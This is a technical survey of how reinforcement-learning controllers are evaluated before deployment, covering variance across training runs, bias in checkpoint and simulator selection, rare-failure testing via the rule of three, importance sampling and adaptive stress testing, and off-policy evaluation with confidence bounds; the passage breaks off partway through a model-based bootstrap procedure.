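Three to ten training runs were normal in research in 2021. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small groups of these runs to see how far a published score might stray by luck. They recommend reporting an interval, which can be computed by bootstrapping. A program draws runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, until it has as many as it started with. It then recalculates the score and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores forms the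 interval. The bootstrap is "stratified" if the program draws separately within each game. The intervals were reliable from about ten runs, but too narrow with three.

Agarwal and colleagues propose scoring algorithms by the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median, which took 50 to 100 runs to estimate reliably on these games. This is useful for comparing algorithms, but it discards the worst runs, which matter most for safety. If a quarter of the runs end in disaster, the interquartile mean is the same however bad the disaster is.

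Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure the bad cases directly. Their main tool is conditional value at risk, the average of a chosen share of the worst results. Microsoft's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, averages the worst 1% of training runs. Chan and colleagues apply the measure to four things:

- the drop in return from one test to the next during training;
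- the drop from the best return so far, which adds up many small losses;
- the final return of each training run;
- the return of each episode under one finished policy.

In one study, five algorithms were each trained 30 times on each of a set of simulated robots, and each final policy was then run 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median return during training, but their finished policies were relatively unreliable. An engineer who chooses an algorithm by its typical return may therefore get a controller whose bad episodes are worse. Researchers still use the study's reliability measures, for example in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

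The spread between training runs is useful even though only one of the trained policies will run the machine and the engineer can throw away a run that has plainly failed. If one run levels off well below the others, the training method can do better than that run's plateau. And if the engineer has to train the controller again, the new run may be one of the bad ones.

### The best checkpoint looks better than it is

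At the end of training, an engineer typically has many checkpoints and picks the one with the highest test score. On average, that score is higher than the checkpoint's true performance, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their test scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, because the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87. If the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 100 and each test has 100 episodes, the standard error is 10 and the highest score is about 19 points too high on average. With 20 episodes per test, it is about 42 points too high.

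Smolyanskiy and Shock measured how much choosing the best of 20 checkpoints inflated the scores of two of their lander controllers. The controllers scored 217 and 193 on the 100 episodes used to choose them, but 190 and 184 on 100 new episodes. The gap between them shrank from 24 points to 6, which was within the noise.

Choosing a checkpoint by its safety record also makes it look safer than it is. Suppose each of the 20 checkpoints fails in 2% of episodes. Any one checkpoint has a 13% chance of completing 100 test episodes without a failure, but there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 will. An engineer who searches for a checkpoint with a clean record will therefore very likely find one, even though it is no safer than the rest.

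The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh episodes and rely only on the second result. If that checkpoint fails and the engineer turns to the runner-up, the runner-up must be tested on another new set of episodes, because the previous set has now been used for selection.

The second test must also run the controller exactly as it will run in service. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained one policy to copy human pilots, who fired the main engine in short pulses. The policy averaged 186 points when it sampled its actions, but −190 when it always took the most likely action, because a 55% probability of firing then meant that it fired at every step.

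Return alone is not enough for this test. On the fresh episodes, the lander controller with the slightly higher average return had 5 catastrophic episodes in 100, and the other had 1. These counts are too small to show which controller was safer, but an engineer who looked only at the averages would have had no reason to suspect a difference in safety.

### When further training makes a controller worse

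Training for longer is not always the cautious choice. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a surface that never changed. The return, averaged over 30 runs, rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode.

Most units in the network had become dormant by then. The network had gradually lost its ability to learn from new data, a problem Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. (Forgetting is a separate problem, in which a network loses what it has already learned.) Loss of plasticity can happen even when the task stays the same, because the policy visits different states as it changes, which changes the data the network learns from.

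Moalla and colleagues found similar collapses in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. In the collapsed networks, nearly all units in the last hidden layer were inactive, so the policy chose among its actions with the same probabilities in every state. PPO's method of limiting policy changes did not prevent this, and the networks could not recover.

Three changes inside the network are warning signs of a collapse in performance: the signals entering the last hidden layer grow, the layer represents fewer distinct features, and more of its units stop responding. But the signals grew in every task, including those where performance held up, so their growth alone does not predict a collapse.

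Two remedies have worked in experiments. Dohare and colleagues continually reset a small share of little-used units and lightly penalised large weights. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) capped the size of the weights, which let PPO keep improving on several robot tasks where its performance otherwise declined.

Research from 2026 suggests that the timing of a collapse is harder to predict. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of random exploration in PPO significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) tested the effect of sensor and action noise in three simulated control tasks. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder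 tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value learning did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity. A training run without noise may therefore be a poor guide to how long the same controller can train on a machine with noisy sensors.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that plasticity loss was strongest early in training, so even an early plateau may come from a network that can no longer learn. An engineer can test for this by training a fresh network on the same task. If the fresh network overtakes the old one, the old one had plateaued before it finished learning.

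A good return does not show how close a run is to collapse. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), researchers briefly raised the learning rate once while training controllers for a simulated running robot. PPO, SAC and TD3 had comparable returns before the increase, but PPO then collapsed and never recovered, while the other two remained stable.

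### Training too long on a simulator

Training in a simulator has the checkpoint problem on a much larger scale. Training searches a vast number of policies for the one with the highest simulated return, and some of that return may come from errors in the simulator.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. Suppose the engineer does not know the machine's exact masses and friction, and trains on $n$ simulated versions with randomly chosen values. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the average return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ on those $n$ versions, and $J(\theta)$ its average over all plausible versions. Then

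$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \ge 0 .$$

The best simulated return is too high on average, even if the simulator's errors are as likely to be favourable as unfavourable. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows.

In the most severe collapse that Smolyanskiy and Shock recorded, the return the planner predicted near the ground doubled, while the return it collected fell to −17. Their prediction network, which served as the simulator, badly underestimated the penalty for crashing. For a crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted a reward of −7 to −10 instead of −100. It made this error in every run they checked, including those that never collapsed, so the error alone does not explain the collapses.

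Performance collapsed in five of Smolyanskiy and Shock's eight runs, usually while the network's predictions of recorded flights were still improving. They screened 108 statistics computed from the network and the recorded data, and none predicted the collapse reliably. An earlier version of their paper reported such a predictor based on a single run, but they withdrew it when it failed on others. They concluded that flying the planner was the only practical check on this task.

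A better simulator can greatly improve the policies trained in it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) used the same algorithm to train policies entirely inside two learned simulators, then tested them in the real task environment. Policies from the baseline simulator failed in three of four tasks, while policies from the simulator that had learned from better-chosen data came close to the best possible return in all four.

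Nobody knows in advance how accurate a simulator has to be, as Ben Recht argues in *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post on simulation in control. He describes a driving study in which a crude model of the car worked as well as a detailed one. But two systems that behave almost identically by themselves can behave very differently once a controller is attached. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), the usual practice in robotics is to train in simulation, run the policy on the robot without further training, and correct the simulator where its behavior differs from the robot's. The first run on the robot therefore also tests the simulator.

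Two published stopping rules guard against simulator errors during training:

- Muratore and colleagues estimate how far the current policy falls short of the best policy for a new set of simulated versions. Training stops when the upper confidence limit on this shortfall drops below a chosen threshold. Their policies then worked on a real ball-balancing table and a real cart-pole without further training. The rule covers only machines that resemble the simulated versions.
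- *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) trains several models on the same real data and stops improving the policy when its performance across them stops rising. A policy that exploits an error in one model is likely to do worse in the others. The program then collects new real data and repeats the process.

Stopping training too early can also sacrifice improvement. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for imperfect rewards that requires a limit on how far the written reward can differ from the true goal. The rule stops training as soon as performance on any goal within that limit would start to fall, so it often stops while performance on the true goal could still improve.

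### A protocol for deciding that training has finished

Kuang and Leung (2019), in *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Effective Policy Adoption and Validation*, propose a strict-looking rule for critical uses such as aviation, which is to adopt a policy after $m$ successes in a row. If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, this takes on average

$$\frac{1-p^m}{(1-p)\,p^m}$$

trials. A controller that fails once in 100 trials will produce 100 successes in a row after about 173 trials on average. With unlimited attempts, every controller that sometimes succeeds will pass eventually. Kuang and Leung suggest a limit on the ratio of trials to required successes, which the engineer should fix before the trials begin.

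The same applies to checks on the return curve. Safety violations need a separate curve, because the average return can hide a rise in failures.

The protocol below assumes that returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100. Other tasks will need other numbers.

1. Before training, write down the tolerance, the window, the highest acceptable rate of safety violations and the maximum training budget.
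2. Train at least ten seeds with the same settings, and plot every run separately.
3. At regular intervals, test each run's latest checkpoint on 100 episodes, with the policy set up exactly as it will be in service. Plot the return and the number of safety violations on separate curves.
4. Compare the average return over the last ten tests with the average over the ten before. The difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so its 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. Call the run level only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. A tolerance of 15 points is workable, but with 5 points no run could pass without more test episodes. Check also that violations are not rising.
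5. Continue one copy of each level run with smaller steps and another with unchanged settings for half as long again. If the first copy improves, training has not finished. If the second gets worse, go back to a checkpoint from before the decline and look for the cause.
6. Choose one checkpoint, ruling out any with too many violations before comparing returns.
7. Test it on fresh episodes, including simulated versions of the machine that played no part in training, and on the real machine if that can be done safely. Base the decision on these results alone. If the checkpoint fails, use new episodes for the next candidate. The number of episodes depends on how rare the failures have to be.

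## How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

The rarer a failure has to be, the more fresh episodes the final test needs, and dangerous machines can require millions. Engineers can reduce this number by concentrating the tests on dangerous conditions, but the result then depends more on how well they know the conditions the controller will operate in.

### Why the average return hides rare harm

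Suppose a controller crashes once in 10,000 episodes, and each crash lowers that episode's return by 1,000 points. The crashes lower the average return by only 0.1 points. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, a test of 10,000 episodes measures the average with a standard error of 1 point, which is ten times the effect of the crashes. Even with 4 million episodes, the standard error would still be half the size of that effect. Counting the crashes takes far fewer episodes, because ordinary variation in the return does not affect the count.

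Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling. After just under 300,000 training episodes, a typical robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An engineer testing it on random starting poses would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at regular intervals during training. In a 500,000-episode evaluation, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. Much longer tests showed that the failure probability did not fall steadily as training went on. The last version was therefore not a reliable choice, even though the average return usually rises fairly steadily during training.

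### The rule of three

A test without failures still sets an upper limit on how often the controller fails. If it fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 .$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

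$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a controller whose failure probability is above $3/n$ has less than a 5% chance of completing $n$ trials without a failure.

To show that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 trials, an engineer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these trials take three weeks of continuous running. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million trials, or 57 years. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

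A controller's failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials and the controller fails on average once in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails on average once in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

The engineer can plan a longer test that permits one failure. The upper bound after one failure is about $4.7/n$, so this test needs about 4,700 trials for the same limit. But the engineer has to choose this plan in advance. If someone plans 3,000 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4,700, a controller with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has an almost 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

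The trials must also resemble the controller's real work. If all 3,000 take place on the same dry road, they say nothing about ice.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

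This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. The times are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| Human drivers, per 100 million miles | To show the rate is no higher, if no failures occur | To measure the rate to within 20% | To show a 20% improvement |
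|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit, because the precision of the measurement depends on the number of failures. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) shows that for rare crashes, the standard error of any unbiased estimate of the crash probability is at least about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the true value, where $k$ is the expected number of crashes in the data. The error is therefore at least about 50% with four expected crashes and 10% with 100. Reaching Kalra and Paddock's 20% margin at 95% confidence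 would take enough driving to cause about 96 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release cannot by itself show that a car is safe enough. They recommended combining it with simulation and other methods, and expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

The 275 million miles also apply to only one version of the car's policy. A retrained policy can fail where the old one did not, so any change restarts the count unless the engineers can argue that the old miles are still evidence about the new version. For example, if a new policy controls the car only in car parks, the old policy's motorway miles can still count for motorways. This is harder to argue when the engineers retrain a single neural network, because a change meant for one situation can alter its behaviour in others.

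*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes how its author and colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to take earlier evidence into account. They asked how much failure-free driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a controller is either good, failing once in a million trials, or flawed, failing once in 1,000. If the engineers are 90% confident beforehand that it is good, 3,000 trials without a failure raise their confidence to 99.4%. If they start at 10%, their confidence rises to only 69%.

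After a change to the policy, the old version's record can still support some starting confidence in the new one. How much depends on the strength of the argument that the change was harmless, and according to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Testing mostly under dangerous conditions

Nothing dangerous happens in most random tests. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in real operation, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the difference.

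For example, suppose roads are icy on 1% of trips, and a car crashes on 1% of icy trips and never on dry ones. Its true crash probability is one in 10,000. An engineer can estimate it as follows:

1. Choose a different mix of conditions for the test, such as half icy trips and half dry ones.
2. Give each trip a weight, which is the probability of its conditions in operation divided by their probability in the test. An icy trip gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a dry trip gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.
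3. Run the test, add up the weights of the trips that ended in a crash, and divide by the total number of trips.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, and $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of its conditions $x_i$ in operation and in the test. In 10,000 test trips, the car crashes about 50 times, and 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary testing would need 500,000 trips for the same precision.

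Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate if the engineer knows how often each condition occurs. If failures happen only on icy roads, and the engineer assumes that roads are icy on 1% of trips when the real figure is 2%, the true failure rate is twice the estimate.

Choosing difficult test conditions without these weights reveals failures but does not show how often they would occur in normal use. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, suggests selecting test routes by how critical they are. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to shorten such tests, notes that the benefit of this approach is hard to quantify and proposes importance sampling as a solution.

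The method can also underestimate the risk if the engineer has overlooked a danger. Suppose the car in the example also crashes on one in 10,000 dry trips, perhaps because low sun blinds its camera, and this doubles its true crash probability. The test contains only 5,000 dry trips, so there is a 61% chance that none of them ends in a crash and the estimate misses half of the risk. The formula is still correct on average, because such a crash gets a large weight in the tests that include one.

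Programs that search automatically for dangerous conditions can also miss some of them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three separate regions of failure, where such a program easily misses the third and gets the failure probability wrong.

Long tasks create another difficulty, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If a test makes each of 1,000 disturbances just 1% more likely than in operation, the weight of the whole episode is about 1/21,000. The weights can then differ so much that a few episodes determine the estimate. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They train a network on a robot's successes and failures to predict which terrain or pushes will make it fail. The network's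 scores only rank the risks, so estimating a failure rate still requires the weights.

One way to limit the problem is to disturb the system only when it matters, by choosing disturbances based on its current state. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that this gave more accurate failure probabilities in four simulated systems than random testing or earlier forms of importance sampling.

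*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the same principle to certify failure probabilities for a chosen set of starting conditions. The resulting guarantee is closer to what the rule of three provides, but the tests concentrate on conditions that random testing would rarely reach.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

A tester must identify the dangerous conditions before concentrating on them, but a good controller fails too rarely to reveal which they are. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using earlier versions of the controller, which fail much more often. During training, the program records each episode's starting condition, the version of the controller, the amount of random exploration and whether the controller failed. A neural network then learns from these records, without any new test episodes, to predict the chance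 of failure from any starting condition.

To find a failure, the program draws many random starting conditions, runs the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the controller fails. For the humanoid, it drew 10,000 starting poses each time and typically found a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing, a reduction by a factor of about 3,100. For a simulated racing car, it needed about 5 episodes instead of 1,000, and the typical reduction was by a factor of 198.

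These failures alone can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the program picks the worst of thousands of starting conditions. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues combined the predictor with importance sampling. The program draws starting conditions at random, accepts each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and then weights the results to correct for this selection. The square root gives the most precise estimate when the same starting condition leads to failure only sometimes.

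The aim was to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time. This took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the racing car, a 14-fold reduction, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, a 34-fold reduction. These reductions are smaller than those for finding a single failure because a search can stop at the first one, whereas estimating a rate requires counting every kind of failure in the right proportion.

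The reduction in testing depends on earlier versions failing in ways related to the final one's failures. If the final controller has a new weakness, the predictor may steer tests away from it, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk for the humanoid with a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to unfamiliar starting poses. They also suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel and relying on those if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when the new weakness is too rare for random tests to find.

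A simpler method, replaying the starting conditions that had led to failures in training, often found failures much faster than random testing. But one humanoid had learned to handle all of those starting poses and still fell from others.

The experiments ran in simulators, but the method treats the simulator as a black box. The tester only has to set the starting conditions and sample them at the right frequencies, so the same procedure could in principle choose tests for a real machine.

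### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend on a sequence of events rather than on the starting conditions. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in detail, looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another vehicle. Its reward has three parts:

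- a fixed bonus if the episode ends in failure;
- a penalty if it does not, equal to how far the system was from failing, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft;
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more likely way to cause it. Without the third part, it could produce absurd failures, such as an oncoming car swerving into the controller's lane at the last moment.

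Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary found a failure in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued its instruction but before the pilot responded, so the pilot followed the instruction and climbed toward the other aircraft.

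The adversary chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause failures, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters without an adversary, a version of ACAS X failed only 1.7 times per 10,000. The search found no failure in the other 82 encounters, but it may have missed one.

The method needs a simulator that the adversary can control, at least through its random numbers, and that reports the probability of each disturbance. The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. In these tests, the simulated sensors had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, so the adversary could not find failures caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction.

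Adaptive stress testing can also help an engineer decide whether old test results still apply after a policy change. In a variant called differential stress testing, the adversary runs the new and old systems side by side and looks for situations where only the new one fails. Finding even one means the old results do not fully apply to the new system, but finding none does not show that they do.

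### Training the traffic to test the car

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) estimated a crash rate by combining a trained adversary with importance sampling. They started with a traffic simulation in which the other cars behave like those in recordings of real driving. They then used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to decide when one of these cars should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability. The car under test was not trained in this process.

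The network earns more reward when the test measures the crash rate more precisely. A crash with a large weight makes the estimate less precise, so the network learns to cause crashes through manoeuvres that real drivers might plausibly make.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because dangerous moments are rare. In a simpler experiment, where the only aim was to cause crashes, it learned nothing useful. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every step at which no crash was near and joined the remaining steps, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. This discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

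Feng and colleagues simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway until the confidence interval extended 30% either side of the estimated crash rate. This took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed on about 3 in 1,000 drives in the trained traffic and 1.6 in 10 million in ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate matched within the precision of the test. For 25-kilometre drives, the trained traffic required about 940 times fewer drives.

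They also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with about 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic. This cut the number of tests by a factor of more than 100,000 on each track.

The speed-up depends heavily on the traffic model. By the rule of three, 117 crash-free drives in ordinary traffic would only show that the crash probability is below about 2.6%. Almost all of the extra precision comes from the weights, which are only as accurate as the model of how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning it has the same average as a test in their simulated ordinary traffic. That simulation varied the other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather.

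*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a similar approach in a driving test for self-driving cars. One nearby car at a time departs from normal behaviour. The test chooses a manoeuvre more often if it is common in real traffic and likely to cause a crash. According to the later version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the test estimates the risk of a crash using a model of human drivers in place of the car under test. The test yields a crash rate, but it is less efficient if the car struggles in situations that people handle easily, because the test rarely creates those situations.

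### When the simulator is wrong

Faster testing reduces the error from having too few trials, but not the error from an inaccurate simulator. If half of a car's real crashes happen in fog and the simulator has no fog, the simulated crash rate will be about half the true one, no matter how many tests the engineer runs.

A reliable failure rate also depends on how often each scenario appears in the tests. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator for testing self-driving cars, argues that a fixed list of scenarios cannot give a reliable crash rate because it does not reflect how often each one occurs on the road. For industrial processes such as papermaking, *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of simulated tests to find where a controller begins to fail and a separate set, drawn with the expected operating frequencies, to measure how often it fails. When conditions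 differed by 30% from those expected, the share of false go decisions rose from 4.4% to 19.4%.

Trials on the real machine can reveal a hazard that the simulator lacks, but the rule of three still applies to them. If 3,000 representative trials pass without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that such hazards cause fewer than one failure in 1,000 trials. That is too few trials to confirm a simulated failure rate of one in a million.

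## Judging a controller from recorded data before it acts

Many tasks have no simulator good enough for stress tests. For example, no program predicts patients' responses to drugs well enough to test a controller on. But hospitals have records of what doctors did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses such records of an old policy's decisions (here, the doctors' own habits) to estimate the return of a new policy that has never acted.

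### Reweighting old records

Suppose doctors treated 100 similar patients, giving drug A to 80 at random and drug B to the other 20. Fifty-six patients survived on drug A (70%) and 18 on drug B (90%). A new policy would give A 20% of the time and B 80%. Importance sampling works here as it did for the icy roads, except that the policy changes instead of the conditions. A record's weight is the probability of its action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is (56 × 0.25 + 18 × 4)/100 = 86%.

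When an episode contains many decisions, the weights multiply. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, call the result the importance-weighted return of a record:

$$\hat\rho = R \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R$ is the return in the record, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The probabilities of the patient's responses would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the method needs no model of the patient.

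The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If no doctor tried a treatment, for example, weighting the data can't recover its outcome. Thomas and colleagues show that when returns are never negative, such gaps make the estimate too low on average, which is safer than overestimating the new policy.

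### The horizon problem

The product of weights becomes unmanageable in long episodes. Suppose the new policy always takes one action in each state, the old policy took the same action 90% of the time, and an episode has 100 steps. The chance that a record matches the new policy at every step is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 37,600. A matching record has a weight of about 37,600, and every other record has a weight of zero because it contains an action the new policy would never take.

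With 10,000 records, there is a 77% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is 3.8 times that record's return, which may be more than any policy could achieve. The method is still right on average over many data sets, but an engineer with only one data set can't rely on that average.

Checking for rare failures takes far more records. By the rule of three, showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 matching records without a failure. At one match per 37,600 records, the engineer would need about 113 million records. With only ten decisions per episode, 35% of the records match.

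A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. If only one record matches, the estimate is then that record's return, which is at least a possible value. But *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) points out that this biases estimates from few records toward the old policy's return, so a new policy that is worse than the old one looks better than it is.

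### A lower bound on the return

Because a single estimate can be so far off, Thomas and colleagues compute a lower bound instead. The user picks an error rate $\delta$, such as 0.05, and the method returns a number that lies below the new policy's true expected return with probability at least $1-\delta$. The user then deploys the new policy only if this bound exceeds the current policy's return.

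The first test used 100,000 recorded episodes of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each episode had 20 steps, and returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible was over a billion. Because the data could have missed some of those enormous values, a standard inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for an average return that cannot be negative.

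Thomas and colleagues solved this by capping every weighted return at a threshold $c$. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With $n$ records, the bound is

$$\bar Y - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the capped returns. A high cap makes the second term large, and a low cap throws away too much of the average. The best cap here was around 100, at which the second term is less than 0.01, and the bound came out at 0.154. The program chooses the cap from a twentieth of the records and computes the bound from the rest, because the guarantee requires a cap that does not depend on the records it is applied to.

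The second test used an online advertising simulator built from a large company's website data. The current policy produced 0.0765 clicks per 20 advertisements and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. It took 2 million records to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and the lower bound on its click rate was then only 0.077. With 5 million records, the bound rose to 0.0803. The website has hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect this much data within weeks, which an intensive care unit could not do.

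*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) says that this bound may need 10 million records to become tight. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use approximate ones based on the normal distribution.

An average return can hide rare accidents, so an engineer can instead score each episode 1 if nobody is harmed and 0 otherwise, and bound the average score. This takes a very large data set if failures are rare.

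### Testing a policy only once

A lower bound on a policy's performance, like a checkpoint's test score, is reliable only if the test data played no part in choosing the policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore puts a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set. Its algorithm uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy, then tests only that candidate on the test set. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

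On Mountain Car, approving an improvement took 900 records with the strict bound but as few as 50 with an approximate one. The approximate bound was based on bootstrapping, the resampling method that Agarwal and colleagues used to compare training runs. It could have led to more wrong approvals than the permitted 5%, but in these experiments fewer than 0.6% of the approvals were wrong.

The current policy's return may be uncertain too. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes a method that switches only when the new policy's lower bound reaches the current policy's upper bound. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, so the chance of a wrong switch at any given time is at most $2\delta$. The method is for single decisions, such as ranking search results, where the weights don't multiply from step to step.

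### Replacing the weights with a model

If the weights are the trouble, one alternative is to learn a model of the system from the records and run the new policy in that. Hanna and colleagues combined this with bootstrapping:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the records.
2. Fit a model of the system to this sample and simulate the new policy in it.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the resulting returns. The 100th from the bottom is the 95% lower bound.

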